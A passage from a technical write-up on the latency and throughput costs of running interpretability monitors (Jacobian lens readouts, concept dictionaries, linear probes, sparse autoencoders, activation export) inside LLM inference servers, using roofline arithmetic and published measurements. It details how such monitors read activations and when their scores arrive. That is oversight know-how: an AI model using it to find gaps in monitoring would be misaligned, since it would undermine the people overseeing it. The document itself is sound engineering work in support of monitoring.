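*Anthropic's J-Lens*, a LessWrong post about the engineering costs of the lens, sets up the same calculation. The formula printed there has 24 in the denominator instead of 12, but the post's own terms give 12, and so does its figure of 17% for one layer of GPT-2-medium. (In the post's timings the slowdown was much smaller than the arithmetic share.)

Llama-3.1-8B differs a little from the standard design. Grouped-query attention reduces the attention weights to 2.5d² per layer, and the feed-forward block has 10.5d², which makes 13d² in total. Counting the model's own unembedding as well, the share is

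K(d + V) ÷ (13Ld + V).

This matches the earlier figures of 7.2% for one layer and 36% for five. For all 32 layers it gives 231%, or 2.3 times as much arithmetic as running the model.

The extra multiply adds a smaller percentage in larger models because the vocabulary grows more slowly than the rest of the model. If every layer is read (K = L), the number of layers cancels out of the simpler formula, which leaves (d + V) ÷ 12d. For a model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is about 140%. Reading one layer out of 80 adds 1.7%.

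### Reading the lens at every layer

How long the all-layer lens takes with one request depends mostly on how often the GPU reads W_U.

The obvious implementation computes a readout as soon as each layer finishes. For each readout, the GPU reads that layer's J and then has to read W_U from HBM again. The 32 reads of W_U take 10.0 ms, and reading the 32 J matrices adds 0.3 ms. The step grows from 4.6 ms to 15.0 ms, and the user's decoding speed falls from about 215 tokens per second to 67.

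A better implementation saves the activation from each layer and waits until the last one is done. The GPU multiplies each activation by its own J, stacks the 32 results into one matrix, and multiplies them all by W_U together. The arithmetic is the same, but the GPU reads W_U only once:

| Part of the lens, one request | Separate readouts | Stacked readout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 J matrices (1.07 GB) | 0.32 ms | 0.32 ms |
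| W_U | 10.04 ms | 0.31 ms |
| Total added | 10.4 ms | 0.63 ms |
| Increase in step time | 223% | 14% |

Measurements by Mittal and colleagues support this, since processing 64 activations took only a quarter longer than processing one. Saving the activations takes just 262 KB per request. The readouts all arrive at the end of the step, but this matters little to a monitor that can act only between tokens.

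An operator could go further by adding the last layer's activation to the stack as a 33rd row, so that the lens shares the read of W_U that the model already makes to choose the next token. Only the J matrices would then require extra reads, and the increase would fall to about 7%. But this would require changing the server's output code, and the model couldn't choose its next token until the lens had finished multiplying by the J matrices.

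For a full vocabulary, multiplying W_U by each J in advance is a mistake, even though it removes one of the two multiplications. Each product W_U J is as large as W_U, and every layer has a different one, so layers cannot share a read. The 32 products take up 34 GB and take 10 ms to read. They also fill just over half of the memory the server would otherwise use for KV caches, reducing its capacity from about 119 requests of 4,096 tokens to 56.

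For a small concept dictionary, multiplying in advance is the right choice. A thousand stored vectors take up 8 MB per layer, compared with 34 MB for a single J. For C concepts and K monitored layers, the stored vectors contain KCd numbers. The stacked method reads K matrices J and one shared set of C rows from W_U, for a total of Kd² + Cd numbers. The stored vectors are smaller as long as C is below Kd ÷ (K − 1). In the running example, that limit is about 5,100 concepts when monitoring five layers and 4,200 when monitoring all 32.

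Designers of draft models cut the vocabulary for the same reason. *Balancing Coverage and Draft Latency in Vocabulary Trimming for Faster Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that the unembedding accounts for 64% of the computation in a draft model for Llama-3-8B, and proposes dropping the tokens the draft model is least likely to need.

### Handling the scores

The formula so far leaves out the time spent writing and reading the output scores. A full-vocabulary readout produces 128,256 scores per layer, which a program then has to rank or compare with something. For the all-layer lens, the scores take up 8.2 MB per request in bf16. This adds little time for one request, but with 32 requests the scores come to 263 MB, and writing them to HBM and reading them back adds 0.16 ms. A fused kernel can avoid most of this by keeping only the highest scores from each part of the vocabulary.

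Timings of a related technique suggest that this work can take longer than the multiply itself. *DoLa* (2023) aims to make models more factual by comparing the final layer's token scores with those of earlier layers. In the original experiments, it considered eight to ten earlier layers and slowed generation by 1% to 8%. The slowdowns were larger in *Revisit What You See* (2025), where DoLa raised the time per token from 26.0 to 34.2 ms (32%) on one 7-billion-parameter model and from 72.3 to 82.6 ms on another.

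*Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) breaks the time down by stage, with four requests on eight A100s. DoLa increased the time for the unembedding from 0.08 to 0.15 ms per token, and the time for sampling, where the server processes the scores, from 0.18 to 0.38 ms. Nearly three quarters of the added time therefore came after the multiply. The whole step became about 3% slower. The paper's own method, LED, also applies the unembedding to intermediate layers. It kept 92% of normal throughput with 128 requests and 16,000 tokens of context.

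### What happens as the batch grows

With one request, the stacked lens adds little time because 32 activations are far too few to fill the arithmetic units. Each further request adds 32 activations to the lens's multiply by W_U, but only one to each of the model's weight multiplies. The lens's multiply therefore has an intensity of 32 per request and crosses the ridge point at ten requests, while the model's multiplies cross it at about 295. A lens on five layers crosses it at 59 requests.

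Beyond ten requests, each new one adds 34 µs of arithmetic to the all-layer lens. How much this matters depends on what else the request adds to the step. Reading its KV cache takes 160 µs with 4,096 tokens of context, but only 10 µs with 256.

The next table gives the added time for three versions of the lens, again leaving out launches and the handling of scores.

| Requests × context | Step without lens | All layers, separate | All layers, stacked | Five layers, stacked |
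| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 4,096 | 4.6 ms | 10.4 ms (223%) | 0.63 ms (14%) | 0.36 ms (8%) |
| 8 × 4,096 | 5.8 ms | 10.4 ms (180%) | 0.63 ms (11%) | 0.36 ms (6%) |
| 32 × 4,096 | 9.6 ms | 10.4 ms (108%) | 1.4 ms (15%) | 0.36 ms (4%) |
| 64 × 4,096 | 14.7 ms | 10.4 ms (70%) | 2.5 ms (17%) | 0.39 ms (3%) |
| 300 × 256 | 7.6 ms | 10.5 ms (139%) | 10.5 ms (139%) | 1.6 ms (22%) |

With 4,096 tokens of context per request, the stacked all-layer lens never adds much more than a sixth to the step time. The time for its arithmetic grows with the batch, but the time for cache reads grows almost five times as fast. Shorter contexts need less cache reading, so the lens adds a larger share. At 32 requests of 256 tokens each, it adds 29%, twice as much as at 4,096 tokens, and at 300 such requests it takes longer than the model itself.

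Separate readouts take about the same time in every row, because the GPU spends 10 ms reading W_U 32 times whether it has one request or 295. With 300 requests, each separate readout has enough activations to keep the arithmetic units busy, and stacking no longer saves time.

With a concept dictionary of 1,000 concepts on five layers, by contrast, the GPU reads the same 41 MB for any number of requests, and each request adds only one activation per stored vector. Like the model, the dictionary crosses the ridge point at about 295 requests. Excluding kernel launches, it adds 12 µs in every row of the table, at most 0.3% of the step.

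Running the lens alongside the model would help at moderate batch sizes. With 32 requests, the lens is limited by arithmetic and the model by memory, so a server could in principle run the lens for one step while the model reads its cache for the next. The monitor's result would arrive a step late, but only the lens's extra memory traffic would add time, and the increase in step time would fall from 15% to about 7%. With 300 short requests, the chip has too little spare arithmetic capacity for this to work. The model and the lens together need 15.1 ms of arithmetic at the chip's peak speed, twice the length of the unmonitored step.

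Real servers take longer than these calculated times. *How fast can an LLM go?*, a blog post that compares similar calculations with public benchmarks, finds that most configurations reach 20–50% of the ideal speed. A more detailed analytical model can be much more accurate. *LIMINAL*, for example, had a mean absolute error of 7.6% against existing hardware. When bandwidth limits both the model and the monitor, the percentages are more reliable than the milliseconds, because falling short of full bandwidth slows both by the same factor.

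The percentages are probably too low for larger batches, because the lens's running time then depends on arithmetic speed. At the more realistic 70% of peak bandwidth and 40% of peak arithmetic speed used earlier, the stacked all-layer lens still adds 14% with one request. It adds 23% instead of 15% with 32 requests, and about 170% instead of 139% with 300 short ones. The 40% may be pessimistic for a multiply this large. Mittal and colleagues measured between 49% and 97% of the GPU's achievable arithmetic speed with 512 activations.

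### When a monitor adds noticeable latency

If an operator accepts a 1% slowdown, a monitor can add 46 µs to each decode step with one request and 4,096 tokens of context. That is enough time to read 155 MB of extra weights, or about 19,000 linear probes or concept vectors, provided that they run in a few kernels. The same 46 µs covers about 35 kernel launches at 1.3 µs each, or nine at 5 µs, so a monitor split into many small kernels can exceed the limit even if it reads very little data.

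Larger monitors add more time because of their size. Reading W_U once adds 7% to the decode step with one request, and a monitor that reads it separately at several layers adds about 7% for each read. With larger batches and longer contexts, each read is a smaller share of the step but takes no less time.

A monitor can also become limited by arithmetic while the model is still limited by memory. This happens when the number of requests, multiplied by the number of activations per request that share a matrix, exceeds about 295. The slowdown is worst with many short requests, because the model's step is then short relative to the amount of text it produces.

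Quantising the model has a similar effect. With 4-bit weights, a decode step for one request in the running example falls from 4.6 ms to 1.3 ms. If the lens keeps its J matrices and its own copy of W_U in bf16, the stacked all-layer version still takes 0.63 ms, so the slowdown rises from 14% to about 50%.

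## Why can a large readout cost less time than its arithmetic suggests?

Reading the Jacobian lens over the full vocabulary at one layer of GPT-2-medium adds about 17% to the model's arithmetic, but when an engineer timed this in 2026, generation slowed by much less. The GPU probably spent most of each step waiting for the CPU and did the readout in time it would otherwise have wasted. Arithmetic units sitting idle during memory reads can't explain the difference, because with one request the readout increases memory traffic by about the same percentage as arithmetic.

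### The GPT-2-medium timings

GPT-2-medium is a small model from 2019 with 355 million weights, 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The test ran it in fp32 (four bytes per number) on an Nvidia L4, using the Hugging Face Transformers library. The model generated 200 tokens for one request, and the engineer kept the best of three runs. Without a monitor, each token took 18.3 ms. The monitor was a hook that multiplied the activation by one stored vector per concept or, for the full vocabulary, by the product W_U J.

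A dictionary of 1,000 concepts on five layers added less than 2% to the time of a forward pass. Shrinking the dictionary further never brought the slowdown below about 1.2%, even though 100 concepts on five layers account for only 0.17% of the model's arithmetic. Full-vocabulary readouts, by contrast, took far less time than expected from their arithmetic. The engineer guessed that the GPU had enough idle capacity to absorb them, but left the question open.

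That guess can be checked against NVIDIA's specifications for the L4, which list 300 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 30.3 TFLOP/s in fp32. Reading 1.42 GB of weights at that bandwidth takes 4.7 ms. The arithmetic takes about 0.02 ms, and reading the KV cache for 200 tokens takes about 0.13 ms. More than 13 of the 18.3 ms therefore went to something other than full-speed reading or computing.

The table shows how long the GPU would need to read each monitor's weights. The last two columns compare that time with the measured step time and the 4.7 ms minimum. The arithmetic shares exclude the model's own unembedding, as the 17% figure does.

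| Monitor | Share of arithmetic | Extra weights | Read time | Share of 18.3 ms | Share of 4.7 ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 concepts, five layers | 0.17% | 2 MB | 0.007 ms | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 concepts, five layers | 1.7% | 20 MB | 0.07 ms | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Full vocabulary, one layer | 17% | 206 MB | 0.69 ms | 3.7% | 14% |
| Full vocabulary, five layers | 85% | 1.03 GB | 3.4 ms | 19% | 72% |
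| Full vocabulary, all 24 layers | 409% | 4.9 GB | 16.5 ms | 90% | 348% |

The slow baseline explains much of the difference. Even if the GPU did none of the readout's work in idle time, a readout at one layer would add only about 4% to an 18.3 ms step. To show that the GPU did the work in idle time, the slowdown therefore has to be below the figures in the fifth column, not just well below 17%.

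### How the CPU holds up the GPU

By default, PyTorch runs in eager mode, issuing each operation separately as the program reaches it. For each operation, the CPU runs the Python call, and PyTorch's dispatcher picks an implementation that suits the data type and shapes. For some matrix multiplications, a library such as cuBLAS chooses the exact kernel. The CPU then makes a launch call to queue the kernel and moves on to the next operation without waiting for the result, while the GPU works through the queue in order.

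Suppose the CPU needs 14 µs to issue each kernel. If a kernel runs for 50 µs, the queue fills up, the GPU always has work, and the CPU's time doesn't matter. If a kernel runs for only 5 µs, the GPU finishes it and waits 9 µs for the next. A step of 1,000 such kernels takes about 14 ms, and the GPU works for only 5 of them. As a rough rule,

step time = the larger of (CPU time to issue all the kernels) and (GPU time to run them).

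Decoding is launch-bound when the CPU time exceeds the GPU time. A faster GPU or a model with less arithmetic then barely reduces latency. *The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn et al., 2023) examined why reducing FLOPs had often not shortened measured latency, and traced much of the problem to overhead in deep learning frameworks. The same effect seems to explain the GPT-2-medium result, where extra FLOPs did not increase latency.

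When a hook adds a full-vocabulary readout, the CPU issues one large kernel and moves on to the next layer. While the GPU spends 0.69 ms on the readout, the CPU queues about 50 more kernels. The GPU then runs these faster than the CPU can add new ones. If the GPU empties the queue before the step ends, the readout adds only the CPU time needed to issue it. A readout near the last layer leaves less time for this, because the program normally waits for the new token before starting the next step.

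The same mechanism explains the 1.2% floor, which comes to 0.22 ms for five layers, or 44 µs per hook. The GPU needs little more than 1 µs to read 100 concept vectors, so nearly all of the 44 µs must be overhead. The CPU would need about that long to issue three PyTorch operations. When decoding is launch-bound, that time adds directly to the decoding step.

### How much time the CPU takes

*TaxBreak* (Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) measured this overhead on servers with H100 and H200 GPUs. The study recorded a trace of the whole model, then replayed each distinct kernel by itself so that queueing time would not distort the results. It could then separate the CPU time spent in Python, the dispatcher, vendor libraries and the launch itself.

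One test used the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights and 12 layers, on an H200. A forward pass over one 512-token input launched 376 kernels. The CPU took 5.04 ms to issue them, and the GPU took 1.66 ms to run them. About 2.9 ms of the CPU time went to the dispatcher, 1.65 ms to launching and 0.5 ms to Python. With 16 inputs, the CPU time was almost unchanged at 5.52 ms, but the GPU time rose to 15.43 ms. The GPU became slower than the CPU somewhere between four and eight inputs.

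The CPU spends about 13.7 µs per kernel, and launching accounts for only a third of that. *TaxBreak* reports a launch time of about 4.7 µs, while *Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures* (2025) reports about 2.4 µs for an empty kernel on an H100 system. With either figure, most of the CPU time added by an extra operation in eager mode goes to software that runs before the launch.

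GPT-2-medium has twice as many layers as the smallest GPT-2, so it should launch roughly 750 kernels per step. At 13.7 µs each, the launches would take about 10 ms of CPU time, more than double the 4.7 ms needed to read the weights. This estimate supports the launch-bound explanation but is 8 ms less than the measured step. A slower CPU or the library's bookkeeping between tokens could account for some of the difference.

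Llama-3.2-1B has about 2.5 GB of weights in bf16, which an H100 can read in 0.7 ms. But with one request and 512 tokens of context, Vellaisamy and colleagues measured about 19 ms per token on that GPU. GPT-2-medium, a smaller model, takes nearly the same time on the L4, which has less than a tenth of the H100's bandwidth. Memory bandwidth is therefore probably not the main limit.

The CPU also affected the comparison between the two servers. The H200's clock speed was about 10% lower than the H100's, but its server had a faster CPU, which cut the time spent issuing kernels by 10–29%. On one mixture-of-experts model, the H200 server was 13–14% faster overall even though its GPU work took 8% longer. More CPU cores wouldn't have helped, because eager PyTorch issues kernels from a single thread.

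For ordinary models, the overhead matters less as the workload grows. With Llama-3.2-3B, the H200 was idle 78.5% of the time with one request and 512 tokens of context, but under 5% with at least eight requests and 2,048 tokens. Mixture-of-experts models launch many more kernels because the program has to route tokens and run each expert separately. OLMoE-1B/7B launched about 9,300 kernels per decode step, 11 times as many as Llama-3.2-1B. With Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, another mixture-of-experts model, the GPU was still idle 73% of the time with 16 requests at 512 tokens. In eager mode, a large readout could therefore add almost no time to decoding on a mixture-of-experts model at batch sizes where it would clearly slow an ordinary one.

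### Why model size matters

A 7-billion-parameter model on an L4 is not launch-bound, but that need not count against the explanation for GPT-2-medium. Chen timed three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four GPUs, with one request and contexts from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Decoding used a smaller share of the available bandwidth on GPUs with faster memory. The models typically ran at 69% of the speed possible at full bandwidth on the L4, 52% on the L40S, 28% on the A100 and 26% on the H100.

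To test whether the CPU was responsible, Chen recorded each decode step as a CUDA graph, without changing the kernels. Chen had decided in advance that a speedup below about 1.15 times on the H100, or above that on the L4, would refute the explanation. In ten sessions with Qwen-2.5-7B on the H100, the average step time fell from 14.83 to 11.78 ms, a speedup of 1.26 times. On the L4, the speedup was 1.03 times.

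The difference between the two GPUs comes from the size of the model. An L4 takes about 51 ms to read the weights of Qwen-2.5-7B, so the CPU has plenty of time to issue kernels before the GPU needs them. GPT-2-medium's weights take less than a tenth as long to read, but the CPU still has to issue hundreds of kernels.

The graph test only partly supports Chen's conclusion that launch overhead is the binding constraint on the H100. The eager step took about 10 ms longer than the full-bandwidth minimum of 4.6 ms, and CUDA graphs removed only 3 ms of that excess. A diagram in the paper attributes 11 ms to launches, but removing that much should have left a step of about 4 ms. Most of the other 7 ms must have been spent on the GPU, in kernels that ran below full bandwidth or in short gaps between them.

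The time that graphs remove from a step is roughly the time the GPU could spend on extra work without lengthening the step. A full-vocabulary readout for Qwen-2.5-7B would read about 1.1 GB. On the H100 this takes 0.33 ms, well within the 3 ms of idle time. On the L4 it takes 3.6 ms, but graphs removed only about 1.8 ms, so at least half of the readout's time would be added to the step.

Idle time also varies with the CPU that a cloud provider assigns. In an earlier set of three H100 sessions, Chen's eager step took 14.9, 27.3 and 16.0 ms, while the version with CUDA graphs stayed within 0.3 ms of 12 ms. A monitor that adds 0.3 ms of CPU time would slow the eager step by 2% in the first session and 1% in the second.

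### Extra work that doesn't show up in the timings

Mittal and colleagues ran into the same problem with the unembedding matrix. Their small test model launched about 100 kernels per step, at about 15 µs each, for a total of 1.5 ms. The unembedding took between 0.015 and 0.76 ms, depending on vocabulary size, and they could not measure its effect in a full eager step with one request. They timed it separately and recorded the rest of the model as a CUDA graph. With a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, the unembedding took 23% of the total time.

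Launch overhead had therefore hidden an operation that takes nearly a quarter of an optimised step. This is the closest parallel to the lens result, because a full-vocabulary readout is the same kind of multiplication.

*WaveFront Decoding* (2026) describes a similar effect in Ouro-2.6B, a "looped" model that sends each token through the same layers four times. On an RTX A6000, ordinary decoding took about 150 ms per token, while reading the weights four times at full bandwidth would take about 27 ms. The paper's method processes up to four token positions in each pass. The method's advantage normally shrinks as the server handles more requests, since each pass then contains more work, but it shrank less on Ouro. The paper attributes this to launch overhead, which makes latency less sensitive to extra work in each pass.

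### How to confirm the explanation

The launch-bound explanation for GPT-2-medium is inferred from its timings and from measurements on other models. The main alternative is that the GPU was busy throughout but ran its kernels inefficiently, which can happen with small models. After Mittal and colleagues removed launch overhead with a CUDA graph, the body of their test model still took 0.67 ms, about ten times their theoretical estimate. Fixed delays on the GPU should matter less for GPT-2-medium because each kernel runs for longer. Its matrices take up eight times as many bytes in fp32 as the test model's, and the L4 reads more slowly than the A100 they used.

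A profiler such as Nsight Systems, which shows CPU calls and GPU kernels on one timeline, could settle whether decoding was launch-bound. If it was, the kernel times should add up to perhaps 5 or 6 ms of the 18.3 ms, and each gap on the GPU should end just after the CPU's next launch call. With a readout at one layer, the trace should show one extra kernel of about 0.7 ms, followed by a run of kernels with almost no gaps between them. If the kernel times add up to nearly 18 ms, the explanation is wrong.

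The profiler can slow down the CPU. When Chen used PyTorch's profiler, the step time on the H100 rose from 17 to 54 ms, while on the L4 it hardly changed. Kernel times from a trace should therefore be compared with a step time measured without the profiler.

Simpler tests could also check this explanation. If launching kernels from the CPU limits the step's speed, recording the step as a CUDA graph should make it much faster. Storing the weights in 16 bits should make little difference, because it halves the memory traffic but the CPU still has to launch the same kernels. Reading the full vocabulary at five layers should add little more than the 1.2% minimum from kernel launches if the GPU does the extra work when it would otherwise be idle, and about 19% if it doesn't.

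Reading all 24 layers should lengthen the decoding step. The model and the lens together need at least 21 ms of memory reads, or about 26 ms at 80% of full bandwidth, which is roughly the share Qwen-2.5-7B reached on the L4. The step would take 16–45% longer, a small increase given that the lens does four times as much arithmetic as the model.

### What changes on an optimised server

Production engines rarely launch decode kernels one at a time. *Foundry* (2026) describes CUDA graphs as the de facto standard for speeding up language-model inference, because decoding consists of many short kernels. With CUDA graphs, the GPU no longer waits for the CPU to launch each kernel, so the baseline step is shorter and the GPU loses the idle time in which the readout could run without lengthening the step.

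For GPT-2-medium, the shortest possible step is 4.7 ms, and a full-vocabulary readout at one layer would add 14% to it. In the eager test, the same readout should add no more than about 4%. For a small dictionary, the percentage should instead be lower at the shortest step, because each hook took about 44 µs in the eager test, while launching an extra kernel inside a CUDA graph takes 1.3 µs on an H100. If the L4 is similar, 100 concepts on five layers would add about 0.3% to the shortest step, compared with the measured 1.2%. Measurements on a small model in an unoptimised stack can therefore understate how much a large readout's GPU work slows decoding and overstate how much an extra launch does.

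Hazy Research's *We Bought the Whole GPU* (2025) reports that vLLM and SGLang used only about half of an H100's bandwidth when running Llama-3.2-1B with one request. The rest is lost while each kernel starts and finishes on the GPU itself, and a readout that runs as a separate kernel can't fill those gaps.

With 2,048 tokens of context, Chen's eager version of Llama-3.1-8B took about 16 ms per step on an H100. Chen calculates a minimum of 4.9 ms, counting all 16 GB of weights. A full-vocabulary readout at one layer takes 0.31 ms just to read W_U, which is about 6% of the minimum but 2% of the eager step. In the eager version, the GPU may do some or all of this reading in time it would otherwise spend idle.

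## Why can a tiny probe slow a server down?

A linear probe takes almost no time to score an activation, but getting the activation out of a serving engine can take much longer. Many tools read activations through Python code, which forces the engine to run without CUDA graphs. Some also copy the activations to the CPU and make the GPU wait for the copy. A server avoids both delays if it scores the activations on the GPU, inside the CUDA graph, and copies out only the scores.

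### Python hooks and CUDA graphs

A PyTorch forward hook is a Python function that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen part of the model, such as layer 16, finishes running. Hooks work in eager mode, where Python runs at every layer.

To record a CUDA graph, the engine runs an ordinary forward pass in capture mode. As *Foundry* explains, the CUDA software records each kernel launch and memory copy, and the dependencies between them. When the engine later replays the recording, no Python code runs inside the model, so PyTorch never calls the hook.

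A recording also fixes the shape and memory address of every tensor. Engines therefore record a graph for each of several batch sizes and pad smaller batches to fit. In an example from *CoRun*, a batch of 31 tokens gets one dummy token so that it can use the graph for 32. Prompts vary too much in length for this, so engines commonly process them in eager mode.

Tools that depend on hooks avoid this problem by switching graphs off. In vLLM they set `enforce_eager`, which applies to the whole engine, so even a probe that reads only the last token of the prompt slows down every token of the reply, including replies to requests that nobody is monitoring. vLLM's documentation shows that the option also turns off torch.compile, which merges small operations into fewer kernels. A separate setting turns off only graphs.

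In *ProbeX*, forcing eager mode raised time per output token (TPOT) by 194% on vLLM and 76% on SGLang. If a normal step takes about 7 ms, as Yu and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B on vLLM, a 194% increase would bring it to about 20 ms. Chen measured 16 ms in eager PyTorch, which is in the same range, so launch overhead and the loss of compiled kernels could plausibly account for the whole slowdown.

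ProbeX is one developer's code repository, with 19 commits and a write-up. Anyone can recompute its main numbers from the stored results, but checking the measurements requires rerunning them on rented GPUs. According to the repository, absolute latencies depend on the host machine, but the ratios reproduce.

Two research groups have found slowdowns of similar size. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on Qwen3-4B in vLLM on an H100. With a Python hook, the server kept only 35–49% of its normal throughput. (A 194% increase in TPOT corresponds to keeping 34%.) *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) compared vLLM with NNsight and TransformerLens, two research libraries that run models eagerly. On Llama-3.1-8B, the libraries took 154–494% longer per token when probing or steering the model. That comparison covers entire software stacks, so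 hooks probably explain only part of the difference.

ProbeX's developer used vLLM-Lens as the reference for hook-based reading. vLLM-Lens is a vLLM plugin for interpretability research on large open-weight models, including models running across several machines. It lets researchers apply probes and steering to different requests in the same batch. In an offline test with OPT-30B, extracting one layer's activations for every token made generation about 20% slower than plain vLLM. The slowdown was probably smaller than in ProbeX because the larger model and batch made decoding less launch-bound.

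### Reading the activation inside the graph

ProbeX avoids the penalty by adding a custom operation, or tap, inside the chosen layer. The tap uses only fixed-shape GPU operations to copy the layer's activations into a buffer at a fixed address. The engine records the copy with the other operations and repeats it at each replay, which kept the increase in TPOT to about 0%.

This matches the arithmetic. With 32 requests in the running example, one layer's activations take up 262 KB. Reading and rewriting them takes about 0.2 µs at full bandwidth, and launching the copy inside a graph takes about 1.3 µs, while the whole step takes 9.6 ms.

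The tap has to read the right tensor. In both engines, a Llama layer returns two tensors whose sum is the residual stream. Khatri warns that a simple hook would take the first, which is only the output of the feed-forward block. A probe trained on the residual stream would then give meaningless scores without an error message. ProbeX's tapped activations had a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with those from Hugging Face Transformers.

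The developer also tried combining the probe's two steps, gathering the activations and multiplying them by the probe's vector, into one kernel. This fused kernel was no faster than ordinary PyTorch code at the batch sizes typical of decode, but it was 4.7 times faster at a large batch. With several probes, Nvidia's standard matrix library cuBLAS was faster than the fused kernel, presumably because scoring several probes at once is an ordinary matrix multiplication. For a single probe during decode, keeping CUDA graphs on therefore matters far more than writing a special kernel.

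Zhang and colleagues measured complete monitors inside the graph, including the rules that turn scores into decisions. Every monitor they tested kept at least 96.4% of normal throughput with vLLM's default optimisations on. When they used the same monitor structure on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, throughput stayed at 98.6–99.4% of normal, because the monitor's work per step stayed nearly constant while the model's grew. Blum and colleagues ran nine interpretability programs inside the graph on A100s, one at a time, and lost 1.84% of throughput on average. A probe on a single layer was among the programs that reduced throughput least. The losses add up when programs run together, and six of them reduced throughput by 9.7% compared with plain vLLM.

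Reading inside the graph doesn't help when the monitor has large weights. Blum and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a long list of features and can take up gigabytes. One autoencoder raised the time per token by 2.6–9.1%, and five raised it by 13.5–42.8%. Zhang and colleagues avoided most of this by computing only the features that their rules used. Their rules for Qwen3-4B used 15 of the 163,840 features in a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder. In bf16, the weights for those 15 features take up about 77 KB, compared with 840 MB for all 163,840. This works only if each feature's value can be calculated without the others.

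Attention scores are also harder to read than the residual stream, because modern attention kernels compute them in small blocks on the chip and never write the full set to memory. In Blum and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B with 16,000-token prompts, recomputing the scores raised the time per token by 22.7%. Their modified attention kernel, which saves only scores above a threshold, reduced the increase to 4.9%.

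A tap can also stop the compiler from merging the operations on either side of it, which may change rounding. Yu and colleagues found that reading the residual stream left the output identical bit for bit, while reading attention queries and keys changed it slightly in bf16.

Adding the tap to the recorded graphs or removing it normally means recording them again. Restarting vLLM to do this took 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B. Blum and colleagues' system can instead disable a program's kernels within the existing graph, which takes microseconds and leaves no measurable slowdown.

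### Copying activations to the CPU

Many monitoring tools score activations on the CPU, so they have to copy them off the GPU. For the running example, the table compares copying the activations with sending only a four-byte score. The last column assumes 32 requests of 4,096 tokens and the calculated throughput of 3,330 tokens per second.

| Data sent to the CPU | Per token | Per decode step, 32 requests | Per day |
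| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One score | 4 bytes | 128 bytes | 1.2 GB |
| Activation at one layer | 8,192 bytes | 262 KB | 2.4 TB |
| Activations at all 32 layers | 262 KB | 8.4 MB | 75 TB |

An H100 can send about 64 GB/s to the CPU over its PCIe link, so sending even 8.4 MB takes only 0.13 ms, or 1.4% of a decode step. The delay can be smaller if the GPU keeps computing during the transfer.

A tiny probe can slow a server down by making the CPU and GPU wait for each other. During a synchronous copy, the CPU waits until the GPU has finished all its queued work and delivered the data. The GPU's queue is then empty, so the GPU sits idle until the CPU issues the next kernel. A tool that copies after every layer of a 32-layer model creates 32 of these gaps in each step, and copying one number leaves a gap almost as long as copying a whole vector.

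Zhang and colleagues found that the server kept only 22% of its normal throughput with 128 requests when the CPU evaluated the transcoder's 15 features, because each feature value required a separate wait. The vLLM settings that CPU evaluation requires caused part of the loss, reducing throughput by 15–19% on their own. One of them turns off asynchronous scheduling, in which the CPU prepares the next step while the GPU runs the current one.

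Sending a score from the GPU to the CPU need not add a wait. The engine already synchronises with the CPU at the end of each step to schedule the next one, and Blum and colleagues copy the scores asynchronously at the same time.

### DMI-Lib and bulk export

Researchers who want to study activations later need the whole activations rather than only scores. Yu and colleagues at the University of Maryland built DMI-Lib, released in May 2026, to export them while the GPU keeps working.

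The user places HookPoints in the model's code. Each one looks like an ordinary PyTorch module but launches a GPU kernel that copies the activation into a ring buffer, a reserved block of GPU memory that the system fills in order and then reuses from the start. The kernel then writes the data's location to memory that the CPU can check with little overhead. A separate CPU thread checks for new locations, collects the data in batches with asynchronous copies, and only then matches each activation to its request. The GPU waits for the CPU only if the buffer fills up. All of this works with CUDA graphs.

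The researchers tested three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on an H100. In offline jobs using Hugging Face Transformers, DMI-Lib added 0.4–6.8% to the running time. PyTorch hooks at the same seven points per layer added 34–60%, and NNsight added 54–71%. In live serving on vLLM, where DMI-Lib exported the activations of every layer, the overhead averaged about 6% under moderate load. For Llama-3.1-8B, the time per output token rose from 7.0 to 7.3 ms.

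A test on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, with 64 requests, helps to separate the cost of losing optimised execution from the cost of waiting for copies:

| Method | Keeps optimised execution | Copies block the GPU | Added time, prefill | Added time, decode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DMI-Lib | Yes | No | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| Hugging Face's built-in export | Mostly | Yes | 106% | 11% |
| DMI-Lib without the ring buffer | No | Very little | 22% | 64% |
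| PyTorch hooks | No | Yes | 114% | 117% |

During decode, losing optimised execution slows the server more than copying activations does, because each request produces only one token's activations per step. Copying matters more during prefill, when each request produces activations for 128 tokens at once.

The buffer takes memory that the server could have used for KV caches. With a 2 GB buffer and compiled execution, the H100 running Qwen3-14B could fit at most 116 requests in a batch, compared with 124 without DMI-Lib. In the running example, 2 GB would hold the caches of about four requests with 4,096 tokens each.

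A buffer helps only briefly if the model produces data faster than the link can carry it. In a test that only processed prompts, a small set of HookPoints added 13–32% to the running time, but turning on all 325, including attention patterns, added 575–726%. A bigger buffer only delayed the slowdown. DMI-Lib lets the user either slow the model down to keep all the data or skip some requests. In one overloaded test, skipping requests reduced the added time from 692% to 56%.

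The project's page, *DMI*, describes the project as a research preview and lists online monitoring as a future application. For now, the project is better suited to collecting data than to stopping a harmful reply.

IBM's vLLM-Hook lets developers capture a model's internal states for monitoring or document ranking, and also change them to steer the output. It was by far the slowest option in Yu and colleagues' tests. Even at one request per second, TPOT was five to eight times the normal figure, because every hook made a synchronous copy and prevented graph replay. However, they tested version 0. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign that keeps CUDA graphs by default and still offers eager hooks as an option. The paper reports that the decoding overhead is small but doesn't give a figure.

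vLLM also has its own export feature for hidden states, but it isn't designed for watching replies. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, its documented version saves activations only for prompt tokens. It also borrows the machinery of speculative decoding, and IBM's *vLLM.hook* page points out that it has to load a draft model, which leaves less room for KV caches.

### Matching activations to requests

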